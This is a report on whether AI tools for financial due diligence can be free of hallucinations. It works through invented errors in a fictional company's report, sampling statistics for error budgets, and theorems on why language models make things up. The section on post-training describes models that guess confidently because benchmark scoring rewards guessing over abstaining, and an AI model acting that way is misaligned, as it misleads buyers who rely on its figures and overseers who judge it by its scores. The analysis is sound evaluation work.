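# Hallucination-proof AI for financial due diligence: what reliability would require and whether it is achievable

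## What financial due diligence is and how AI gets it wrong

Financial due diligence is the investigation of a company's earnings, cash flows, assets and debts before someone buys it, lends to it or invests in it. It is part of a wider due diligence process in which separate teams of accountants, lawyers and consultants read the company's records and test its owners' claims. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, now do a growing share of the reading, calculating and drafting. They sometimes state things that are false or that the records do not support, which engineers call hallucinations. One wrong figure in a diligence report can change the price of a company by millions. Software firms have begun to sell tools that they describe as free of hallucinations, but whether any tool could be depends partly on which errors count as hallucinations.

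Large firms are already adopting AI for due diligence. Sugue's *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* (2026) reports that the law firm is building a tool with OpenAI to produce diligence reports in hours instead of several days, with lawyers still overseeing the work. PwC's *Reimagining deals for the Age of AI* (2026) announced a partnership between the accounting firm's deals practice and ToltIQ, an AI platform for diligence in private markets.

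### Who orders the work and what the teams examine

The client is usually a buyer, either a company's acquisitions team or finance chief, or a private equity fund, which buys businesses partly with borrowed money and sells them some years later. In vendor due diligence, which is common in Europe, the seller instead pays for one report for all the bidders, and the accountants normally take on a legal duty of care to the eventual buyer. Lenders often ask a borrower to commission a report before they commit money.

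ICAEW's *Financial Due Diligence* (2024), a guideline that PwC wrote for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, describes these arrangements and lists what a financial team would cover in most deals. The team studies trading trends, the cost base, underlying earnings, cash generation and working capital. It looks for debts and other liabilities that the buyer will have to fund, and for accounting policies that leave room for judgement. It also checks the price and payment terms in important contracts.

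Lawyers look for other kinds of liabilities, such as lawsuits, regulatory breaches and contracts that a sale would disrupt. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven et al., 2026) describes a prototype that a German research institute and a law firm built for this work. Sellers' folders don't reliably show what matters legally, so lawyers often have to open a document to find out what it is and who should read it. The prototype sorts documents into 72 types across 14 areas, from employment and real estate to insurance and subsidies. Its sample report puts the lawyers' findings in tables with columns for topic, issue, recommendation and risk rating.

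The commercial team asks whether the business plan is believable. It examines the market, the competitors and the customers, then challenges the forecasts of revenue and margin. ICAEW's *Commercial Due Diligence* (2025), written by KPMG and Luminii Consulting, puts a typical exercise at three to six weeks. Much of the evidence comes from outside the company, through surveys, published market research and interviews with customers and industry experts. Other specialists may cover tax, pensions, technology and the environment.

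Most of the company's own documents reach these teams through the data room, a secure website that the seller fills, so the buyer's software searches a collection that the seller chose. *The definitive guide to document types required for M&A virtual data rooms*, from Intralinks, lists what buyers expect to find: three to five years of audited accounts, ledgers, tax returns, customer and supplier contracts, leases, patents, employment terms, board minutes and files on litigation. Intralinks, which sells data rooms, also advises sellers to keep drafts and superseded versions in separate, labelled folders. In an auction, the seller opens the room in stages. Bidders see little before their first offers, and the seller releases the most sensitive files only when one or a few buyers remain.

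### From reported profit to price

Buyers typically price a company as a multiple of its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The reported figure may make the business look stronger or weaker than it is, so a quality-of-earnings analysis adjusts it to what the accounting firm BDO calls the "sustainable run-rate" of EBITDA, the level the company can keep up.

Take an invented company, Calder Pumps, which makes pumps for water utilities. Its accounts for 2025 show EBITDA of £6.0 million. The accountants remove an insurance payout of £0.5 million that will not recur. The founder draws £0.2 million a year less than a hired chief executive would cost, so they deduct that as well. They add back £0.3 million that Calder spent on moving its factory, once:

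6.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = £5.6 million

At eight times EBITDA, the business is worth £44.8 million instead of £48.0 million, and every £100,000 of error in EBITDA changes the valuation by £800,000. The buyer then subtracts net debt (borrowings and similar obligations, less cash) and adjusts for unusually high or low working capital to reach a price for the shares.

The report also helps the buyer decide whether to go ahead with the deal. Lawyers use it to negotiate the seller's warranties (promises about the state of the company) and indemnities (promises to cover particular losses), and banks use it to decide how much to lend. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026) warns that buyers and sellers could end up in disputes after closing, including over fraud, if nobody properly investigates what the AI produced.

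Financial due diligence differs from an audit, though readers sometimes take the report for one. According to ICAEW's financial guideline, the accountants reconcile management's internal accounts to the audited ones, question the managers and look for inconsistencies. They tend not to trace figures to invoices and bank statements, though they may do so where the risk of misstatement is high. Otherwise, they largely rely on the information being true. A language model that reads the same files depends on the same assumption.

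### How the software works

A language model generates text one small piece at a time, computing how probable each possible next piece is given the words so far and then picking one. Those probabilities depend on the text that developers trained the model on and on whatever the user has given it, such as a set of accounts. The finished sentence doesn't show which of the two a figure came from. Sometimes the figure came from neither, because of how developers train and grade models.

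An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools. To work out Calder's adjusted EBITDA, it might search the folders, open the management accounts, write and run some code, look at the result and decide what to do next. Each step builds on earlier ones, so if the agent opens the wrong file at the start, its answer will be wrong even if it does the later steps well.

A data room can hold thousands of documents, often more than a model can handle well at once. The common remedy is retrieval grounding, which engineers usually call retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. The software cuts the documents into passages, searches for the ones relevant to the question and has the model answer from those. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, recommends searching prose by meaning, but says this generally does not work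 for databases, where the model instead needs a description of the tables and examples of queries. Even with grounding, the search can miss the right passage, and the model can misreport a passage it has.

### Six errors in one report

Suppose that Calder's buyer hands the data room to an agent, and the draft report comes back with six faults.

The first error is a fabricated source. The market section puts growth in demand for utility pumps at 7% a year and cites a consultancy's study from March 2025, but the study does not exist. Errors of this kind have led firms to withdraw published reports.

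The draft also contains a misread figure, giving Calder's bank loans as £4.9 million when the balance sheet shows £9.4 million. Buyers deduct debt from the price pound for pound, so a buyer who trusted the draft would offer £4.5 million too much.

In errors of unit and period, a number from the file is reported with the wrong unit or for the wrong period. The draft gives Calder's capital spending as £1,850, omitting the thousands specified in a heading on the page before the table. Most readers would catch that, but they would be less likely to notice that the 38% gross margin given for 2025 is the 2024 figure, because 38% is an ordinary margin.

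The next error is an unsupported inference. Ellerby Water, also invented, accounts for 31% of Calder's revenue under a contract that runs to December 2027. According to the draft, Ellerby will renew. It may well do so, but the contract contains dates and prices and nothing about anyone's intentions, and nobody has asked Ellerby about its plans.

The fifth fault is a correct calculation from the wrong input. The data room holds two versions of the 2025 management accounts, and the agent opens the superseded one, which shows EBITDA of £6.3 million. It makes all three adjustments correctly and arrives at £5.9 million. Anyone who follows the citation will find the £6.3 million where the draft places it, but the valuation is £2.4 million too high.

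Finally, the draft omits a clause in the Ellerby contract that lets the customer end the contract if Calder changes owner. Sellers attach a disclosure letter to the sale agreement. The letter lists known exceptions to their warranties and limits what the buyer can claim later. If it covers the clause, Calder could lose its largest customer and the buyer could have no claim against the seller.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

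A claim is faithful if it agrees with the document it is based on, and factually accurate if it matches reality. The six errors in these examples are classified differently under the two standards.

| Error | Faithful to its source? | Factually accurate? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | No, there is no source | The study is false; the growth rate could be right by luck | Yes |
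| Misread figure | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong period or unit | No | No | Yes |
| Unsupported inference | No | Nobody knows yet | Yes, if the report states it as fact |
| Correct calculation, wrong input | Yes, to the superseded file | No | Depends on the definition |
| Omission | No claim to compare | No claim to compare | No |

A draft can be faithful to the documents and still be wrong. If Calder's managers booked £0.4 million of profit in December on pumps that left the factory in January, the £6.0 million in the accounts is too high, and a draft that copies it repeats the error. A model might also add from its training that Ellerby serves two million households, which could be true even though no document in the data room mentions it. A program that compares the draft with the data room would flag the claim about households but miss the overstated profit, which matters more to the buyer.

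People use the word "hallucination" loosely enough to matter here. Shoeibi and colleagues list eight types, including wrong values, fabricated entries, unsupported totals and invented references, but not omissions. The list also includes outdated references, though they note that in such cases the model itself "has no issues". By that list, Calder's £5.9 million is probably a hallucination, but it is not one under a strict test of faithfulness.

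Under ICAEW's commercial guideline, an accountant's report must not contain anything false or misleading, or omit anything if the omission would make the report misleading. The missing clause about Ellerby breaks this rule, as does the invented study. A tool that eliminated every hallucination could still produce a misleading report by leaving something out.

### What "zero hallucinations" would have to mean

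In January 2026 Keye, which sells diligence software to private equity firms, launched a tool named Odin. Its press release promised "zero hallucinations, complete transparency, and repeatable outputs", according to nocash.ro's *Prepare for a future where diligence is conducted by coordinated AI agents* (2026). The promise rests on a design in which a language model interprets the investor's question and conventional code then performs the analysis with formulas that people can inspect.

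That design is sound, and it deals with one weakness, the model's own arithmetic. It does much less about the errors at Calder. Code that starts from the superseded accounts will return £5.9 million every time, so repeatable output doesn't protect against that mistake. A question in plain English also has to be translated into the right formula, on the right column, for the right year, and in Odin that step involves the language model.

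Another vendor, Fintool, uses such language loosely. In its undated announcement, *An AI Just Outperformed Wall Street Analysts on SEC Filings*, the chief executive says the firm's checking system "kills hallucinations". The same announcement reports a score of 98% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, so about two answers in a hundred were still wrong.

To make "zero hallucinations" a claim that a buyer could test, a vendor would have to state:

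- which errors count, and in particular whether omissions and correct calculations from the wrong file do;
- whether the zero applies to single claims, to answers or to whole reports (one false claim among 200 means 99.5% accuracy by the first measure and a failed report by the last);
- what the judges compared the output with: the cited page, everything in the data room, or independent evidence about the company;
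- which documents and questions they used, who picked them, and whether the set included poor scans, conflicting versions and questions that the files cannot answer;
- how often the tool declined to answer, since a tool that always declines never hallucinates;
- how many claims people checked, because a small sample can easily contain no errors when the true rate is well above zero.

Keye's announcement came with none of this.

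## How low the error rate must be, and how to prove it

A buyer who wants to test a promise of "zero hallucinations" needs to specify how many errors are tolerable and what evidence would show that a tool stays within that limit. The limit should apply to the whole report, which may make hundreds of claims.

### Which errors count

The specification first defines how to count claims. "Ellerby accounts for 31% of Calder's revenue under a contract that runs to December 2027" contains two claims, since either could be wrong while the other is right. Some claims also matter far more than others. For example, getting the year of Calder's founding wrong would not change the price the buyer pays.

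Under the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing federal bodies (GAO, 2026), a misstatement or omission is material if it would probably influence a reasonable reader's judgement, alone or combined with other errors. Auditors generally set the threshold at 3% of a benchmark figure. They use a third of that amount when planning tests of individual accounts, to leave room for small errors that add up. They can usually ignore errors below 5% of this smaller amount.

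Those fractions of Calder's £5.6 million adjusted EBITDA are £168,000, £56,000 and £2,800. At a valuation of eight times EBITDA, an error of £168,000 would move the valuation by £1.3 million, which may be more than the buyer can accept. It makes more sense for the buyer to start from the valuation error it can tolerate. If that is £500,000, the threshold for errors in EBITDA is £62,500.

Under GAO's manual, even small misstatements can be material because of their nature, and fraud is the usual example. The clause that lets Ellerby leave if Calder changes owner could stop the deal, although it contains no amount.

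False claims, unsupported claims and omissions need separate limits because a tool can reduce one kind by producing more of another. For example, a tool that deletes every doubtful sentence will make fewer false claims but leave out more facts. Omissions also need a different test, since nobody can find a missing fact by checking the report's claims. To test whether a company has recorded all its sales, auditors may pick shipments from the shipping log and look for the matching bills. Calder's buyer could likewise pick contracts from the data room, note their important terms and check whether the report mentions them. That would catch the Ellerby clause, but not a contract that the seller never uploaded.

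### The arithmetic of 400 claims

Suppose the report on Calder makes 400 claims, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. On average the report will contain four errors. The chance that it contains none is

0.99^400 ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

For a report of 400 claims to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, the error rate p must satisfy (1 − p)^400 = 0.95, so p is about 0.013%, or one error in 7,800 claims.

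| Error rate per claim | Average errors in 400 claims | Chance of a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.013% (1 in 7,800) | 0.05 | 95% |

Counting only material claims makes the target easier to reach. If only 60 of the 400 claims could change the price or the decision, an error rate of 1% gives a 55% chance that all 60 are right, and a 95% chance requires an error rate of about one in 1,170. A program that catches some errors before the report is sent would improve the odds further.

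The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. When the agent opened Calder's superseded accounts, every figure it took from them was suspect. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, found the same pattern in 50 spreadsheets that organisations were using. They counted 483 mistakes, which affected 4,855 cells, or about ten cells per mistake.

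Suppose the 400 claims fall into 40 groups of ten, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of a clean report rises to 0.99^40, or 67%. The other third of reports contain at least ten wrong claims. A buyer therefore can't tell from the average error rate per claim how often a report will be clean, so a vendor should also publish the share of whole reports without a material error.

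### The rule of three

Testing a tool means checking a sample of its claims. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent claims is (1 − p)^n. Once n is large enough that this chance falls to 5%, a sample with no errors is good evidence that the rate is below p. The required n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 100 operations of one kind without a certain complication can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 3%.

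To show that a tool makes fewer than one error in 7,800 claims, testers would have to check about 23,400 claims and find no errors. At five minutes a claim, that is 1,950 hours, or about a year of work for one person. The testers will also miss some errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people found an average of 60% of the errors across nine spreadsheet experiments. If the testers did no better, they would have to check 39,000 claims without finding an error to support the same conclusion.

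The claims also have to come from many different deals, since claims about one company tend to go wrong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the links between questions on the same passage tripled the margin of error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Calder's buyer could avoid the problem by counting whole reports. If 59 reports in a row, each on a different deal, were clean, the buyer could be 95% confident that at least 95% of reports are clean.

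A test this strict will also reject good tools. A tool with an error rate of exactly one in 7,800 claims has only a 5% chance of getting through 23,400 without a mistake. To have an 80% chance, it would need a rate of about one in 105,000. Testers can allow one error, but then they need about 37,000 claims. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, recommends choosing the number of cases to limit both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one.

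### An error budget for Calder

The buyer can save effort by being strict only where errors are costly. An error budget divides the total risk the buyer will accept among the kinds of error. Suppose the buyer accepts a 5% chance that the report contains any material fault. The report makes 60 material claims and must mention perhaps 20 facts from the data room.

| Fault | Share of the 5% | Limit | Clean sample needed |
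|---|---|---|---|
| Material claim is false | 1% | 1 in 6,000 claims | 18,000 claims |
| Material claim has no support | 2% | 1 in 3,000 claims | 9,000 claims |
| Report omits a material fact | 2% | 1 in 1,000 facts | 3,000 facts |
| Minor claim is false or unsupported | Outside the 5% | 1 in 100 claims | 300 claims |

The buyer gets each limit by dividing the share of the risk by the number of claims or facts. The chance of at least one fault can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the 5% total holds even if errors cluster. The sample sizes, however, assume independent cases. Testers can use the same claims for the first two rows, so the largest sample is 18,000.

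The last row allows three or four minor errors per report. Many buyers could accept that, as long as none of the errors is an invented source, which would make a reader doubt the rest of the report.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A perfect score on a benchmark of 41 questions shows only that the error rate is probably below 7%. A perfect score on 150 questions would lower that bound to 2%, but a tool with a 2% error rate would still average eight errors in Calder's report.

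Published margins of error can hide this. The usual formula for the standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero for a perfect score even though uncertainty remains. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that margins based on the central limit theorem, which underlies this formula, are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. It adds that such small, specialised benchmarks are becoming more common.

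Even several hundred cases without a final failure can't show that an error rate is low enough for a long report. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain English into a formal language for engineering designs, and a program returned error messages until the output conformed to the rules. Of 604 cases, 309 conformed at the first attempt and all conformed eventually. The paper concludes that the true failure rate is below about 0.5%. At a rate of 0.5%, a report of 400 claims would have a 13% chance of containing no errors.

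The same paper limits its conclusion to the mixture of models and cases that it tested. For diligence software, this means that testing must start over when the model changes. It may also have to start over when the instructions or search settings change, since the result is a different system with an unknown error rate. Rerunning the old test is useful, but developers may by then have tuned the tool to those questions.

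A new type of deal has a similar effect. A tool might get 0.1% of claims wrong for software companies and 1% for manufacturers. If nine-tenths of the test claims concern software companies, its average error rate will be 0.19%, but someone buying a manufacturer faces 1%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a partial remedy, estimating how often each kind of case occurs in real use and reweighting the old results to match. Reweighting can't help with a kind of case that nobody has tested, such as the first insurer the tool reviews or its first data room full of scanned German contracts.

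### How auditors manage with small samples

Auditors base their opinions on much smaller samples. To test whether staff follow a procedure, such as approving invoices before payment, GAO auditors can check 45 items. If they find no lapses, they have 90% confidence that staff skip the procedure less than 5% of the time. If they find one lapse, they need 78 items for the same confidence, and if they find four, they need 158. A tolerable rate of 5% would be far too high for claims in a report, because it would allow 20 errors in 400 claims.

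They can accept it because the sample is only part of their evidence. They also question managers, watch procedures being carried out and compare the accounts with what they expect. When the risk of a material misstatement is high and nothing else supports a balance, the manual requires 95% assurance from detailed tests. When the risk is low, 63% is enough, which by the logic of the rule of three takes about a third as many items.

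Auditors often test amounts of money with monetary unit sampling, which gives every pound the same chance of selection, so larger items are selected more often. For a ledger of £10 million and a tolerable error of £56,000 (0.56% of the total), the rule of three gives a sample of about 540. A buyer could test an AI's report the same way, by selecting claims with probability proportional to their effect on the price.

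This method is weak at finding amounts that are too low. If the draft gives Calder's loans as £4.9 million instead of £9.4 million, they are about half as likely to be selected as they should be, and a loan missing from the draft can't be selected at all. GAO's auditors address this by sampling a related list. For instance, they look for unrecorded bills by checking payments the organisation made after the year end.

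### How often people get it wrong

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for diligence reports written by people. The closest evidence comes from spreadsheets, audits and analysts' valuations.

Panko combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people building spreadsheets on their own made errors in 3.9% of cells. Auditors and other specialists who spent days inspecting 85 spreadsheets in actual use found errors in 94% of them. Experience beyond about six months on a task hardly reduced people's error rates.

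Powell and colleagues' study of 50 spreadsheets found lower rates. Of 270,722 formulas, 1.79% had some fault, including bad habits such as typing a number into a formula, and 0.87% gave a wrong result. Forty-three of the 50 files contained at least one wrong result. These rates are probably too low, because the inspectors were students and recent graduates who couldn't question the people who built the spreadsheets. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) also points out that they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each file. Even at 0.87% per claim, a report with independent errors would have a 3% chance of having no errors.

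Many spreadsheet errors do no harm, but some can be expensive. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, went through 25 files with the people who had built them and confirmed 117 errors. Of these, 47 had no effect on any result, while the largest changed a figure by more than $100 million. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (2026), a catalogue of expensive spreadsheet errors, lists a 2014 report that one cost shareholders of the software company Tibco $100 million. Nine of the 25 files in the 2007 study had no errors, including all five from one small consulting firm, so error-free work is possible, at least in a single file.

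Audit inspections instead measure how often firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, reviews parts of selected audits and reports those that fail this test. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the 2025 rate for the four largest firms as 8%, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates for BDO and Grant Thornton were 34% and 33%. The PCAOB's figure for all the firms it inspected in 2024 was 39%.

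These percentages don't show how many accounts were wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that a deficient audit need not mean misstated accounts, and that inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. At Deloitte they found deficiencies in three of 64 audits. None of the three was among the 12 they picked at random, but a clean sample of 12 is compatible with a true deficiency rate as high as 22%. The recent improvement may also not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget, though it calls this speculation.

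Valuation models are closest to diligence work. *Errors and Questionable Judgments in Analysts’ DCF Models* (Green, Hand and Zhang, 2016) examined 120 models from US brokers' reports. Each model valued a company by forecasting its cash flows and discounting them to the present. The typical model contained three errors of theory or execution and four questionable judgements. Correcting the major errors changed the average valuation by −2% to 14%, depending on the correction. A 14% change to Calder's £44.8 million would be £6.3 million.

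### "No errors" or "no worse than a competent team"

A due diligence tool should do no worse than a competent team. This is a more practical standard than zero errors, because no finite test can show that a tool never makes errors, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that some will remain.

To test this, a buyer could have a tool and a team report on the same deals, then have graders score both reports against the error budget without knowing which is which. Miller recommends comparing two systems question by question. Both usually do badly on the same questions, which makes this more precise than comparing their overall averages. The required sample is also manageable. If good teams get about 1% of claims wrong, a buyer can conclude that a tool is below that rate if it makes no errors in 300 independent claims.

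A tool can meet this standard by matching a human team's average error rate and still carry different risks. Accountants mistype figures and misread contracts, and the partners who review their work know to look for those errors. They may be less ready for a convincing citation to a study that doesn't exist. A tool may also repeat the same mistake across a hundred deals, where a hundred separate teams would make different ones. And if a team's error rate is 1%, matching it still means four errors in a report of 400 claims.

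For Calder, the human standard is reasonable for the 340 minor claims, but the 60 material claims should meet the stricter limits in the budget. To prove that it meets those limits, a vendor would need a sample of 18,000 claims with no errors, then a new sample after each change of model. Checking all 60 material claims by hand would take about five hours per deal, at five minutes each. Until a vendor produces that proof, the buyer should pay for the manual check.

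## Why language models make things up, and whether zero is possible

If developers could build a language model that never makes anything up, nobody would have to check the 60 material claims in Calder's report by hand. Researchers have proved several theorems about whether such a model is possible, but each rests on conditions that software reading a data room doesn't have to meet. Some news coverage has nonetheless taken the theorems to mean that hallucinations can't be stopped.

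### From writing statements to judging them

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Post-training then adjusts it to follow instructions and give useful, accurate answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining creates a tendency to make things up and that the usual post-training fails to remove it. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

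The proof compares writing with an easier task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a threshold, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues show that

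err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a text the model writes contains an error;
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid");
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all plausible ones, and 1/|E| is the threshold;
- δ is a measure of miscalibration: the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real writing that those texts make up.

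If a model gets 10% of the test wrong and the last two terms are small, at least about 20% of what it writes will contain an error.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Falsehoods fill half of it and are equally common, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model misclassifies a falsehood as valid, it has given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes it at least twice as often as the test contains it. The model can also err by giving valid statements too little probability. If it is well calibrated, the texts it rates below the threshold appear in its output about as often as they do in real writing. Valid texts make up at most |V|/|E| of the output in this group, and the rest are falsehoods.

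Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions, so training pushes the model to make that correction. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, so error rates may be higher with real text.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays have no pattern. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

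err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, each a question and a response, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. The bound assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains.

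Suppose a model trains on a billion questions about birthdays, all with correct answers, and 200 million of them concern people who appear only once. The singleton rate is 20%. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.55%, and the third comes to 0.50%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it will get at least

20% − 0.55% − 0.50% ≈ 18.9%

of birthdays wrong.

The number of people who appear only once helps estimate how many never appear. If a fifth of the questions so far were about someone who came up only once, roughly a fifth of future questions will be about someone missing from the training text. The training text always gives a date, so a model that imitates it will also give one for these missing people, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A supplement to the *Nature* version describes a model that memorises every answer in its training text. On other questions,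 it guesses at random as often as the training text would give an answer. Its error rate in this example would be at most about 20.0%, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be.

Private companies are a hard case for a model that answers from its training data. Newspapers, analysts and regulators repeat the revenue of a large listed company many times, but Calder's bank loans might appear in only one set of filed accounts, and the terms of its contract with Ellerby probably appear nowhere outside the data room. A buyer's questions are therefore mostly about facts that appear in the training data once or not at all, which is a worse mix than the theorem assumes.

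The bound doesn't explain every error in Calder's draft. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that published works usually appear in many places, such as authors' web pages and other works' references. Statistics alone therefore don't force a model to invent a consultancy's study. They don't force arithmetic mistakes either, because arithmetic follows rules. A model may also make errors because it is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, partly because models process chunks of words and not letters. DeepSeek-R1, a later model that reasons step by step, counted correctly.

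### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". It often doesn't, according to Kalai and colleagues, because developers choose among models and training methods by their scores on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer. A model that is 10% sure of a date earns 0.1 points on average by giving it, and zero by abstaining. Under this scoring, a model gets the best average score by always guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

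Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score below an answer with minor hallucinations. Many tests also use a language model to mark the answers, which can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that such models favour longer responses, even ones with mistakes, and often miss subtle errors.

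OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

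The *Nature* version includes an experiment on the same test with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who ranked methods by accuracy would have rejected this one, even though it scored higher when a point was deducted for each wrong answer.

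This is good evidence that the usual scores discourage abstention, but weaker evidence that changing them would be enough, since customers may reward guessing too. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to admissions of ignorance. Someone choosing diligence software could easily make the same mistake, because a draft with every box filled in looks better than one with 30 gaps.

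### The earlier theorems

The bound on once-seen facts extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2023. Their model writes documents without any prompt, and no document contains more than one fact. They assume that:

- the training documents are independent samples and contain no falsehoods;
- the facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the training text shows whether an unseen one is true;
- unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true;
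- there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.

The hallucination rate is then, with at least 99% probability, no lower than the share of facts that appear once, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. The 2025 paper adds prompts and allows "I don't know" as a valid response.

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala warn against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. A model can fall below the bound by becoming less calibrated. For instance, post-training reduced hallucinations in OpenAI's GPT-4 but also made it less calibrated on a multiple-choice test.

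Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the stronger claim that no computable model can avoid hallucination. They treat a model as any program that always finishes and gives an output. They represent the truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input. Training can last any length of time, but the model learns about the truth only from examples of inputs with their correct outputs.

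The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century to compare infinite sets. It starts with a table of every model's answer to every question. It then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second question, and so on down the diagonal.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
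|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Truth | No | Yes | No |

Every model in the list is now wrong on at least one question. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. If the correct answer to the nth question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the first n models, every model in the list is wrong on infinitely many questions.

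The argument is valid, but it constructs a truth that depends on what the models answer, whereas the balance of Calder's bank loans is the same whatever a model says. The theorem rules out a model that would be right in every world anyone could define, but a buyer only needs one that is right about Calder.

Xu and colleagues also list ordinary problems that are too hard for models with limited computing time, such as deciding whether some of a set of numbers add up to a given total. An accountant faces a version of this when a customer pays several invoices with one transfer. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no program can always answer correctly while its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. But the accountant can still use a program to search a short list of invoices, and anyone can check a proposed match by adding it up.

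### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers from a table of questions with correct answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are models that have only been pretrained.

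For Calder, the table could hold 500 figures from the audited accounts. The system returns £9.4 million when asked about bank loans, and "I don't know" when asked whether Ellerby will renew its contract. The bounds of Kalai and his co-authors require calibration, and this system is badly calibrated because it never gives countless answers that appear in real writing.

Xu and colleagues define hallucination so strictly that even this system hallucinates, since "I don't know" differs from the correct answer. They concede elsewhere that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that any model that answers a question it has not seen will be wrong in some formal world. A pocket calculator also hallucinates by that standard, because someone can define a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. They also state that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to models that can consult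 outside knowledge, such as a database.

These theorems show that a model can't avoid errors if it has to answer every question, or answer as often as its training text does, using only what it learned in training. They don't rule out eliminating hallucination under other conditions. But the counterexample is of limited use to a buyer, because a table of 500 figures can't write a diligence report and would repeat any errors in the seller's accounts.

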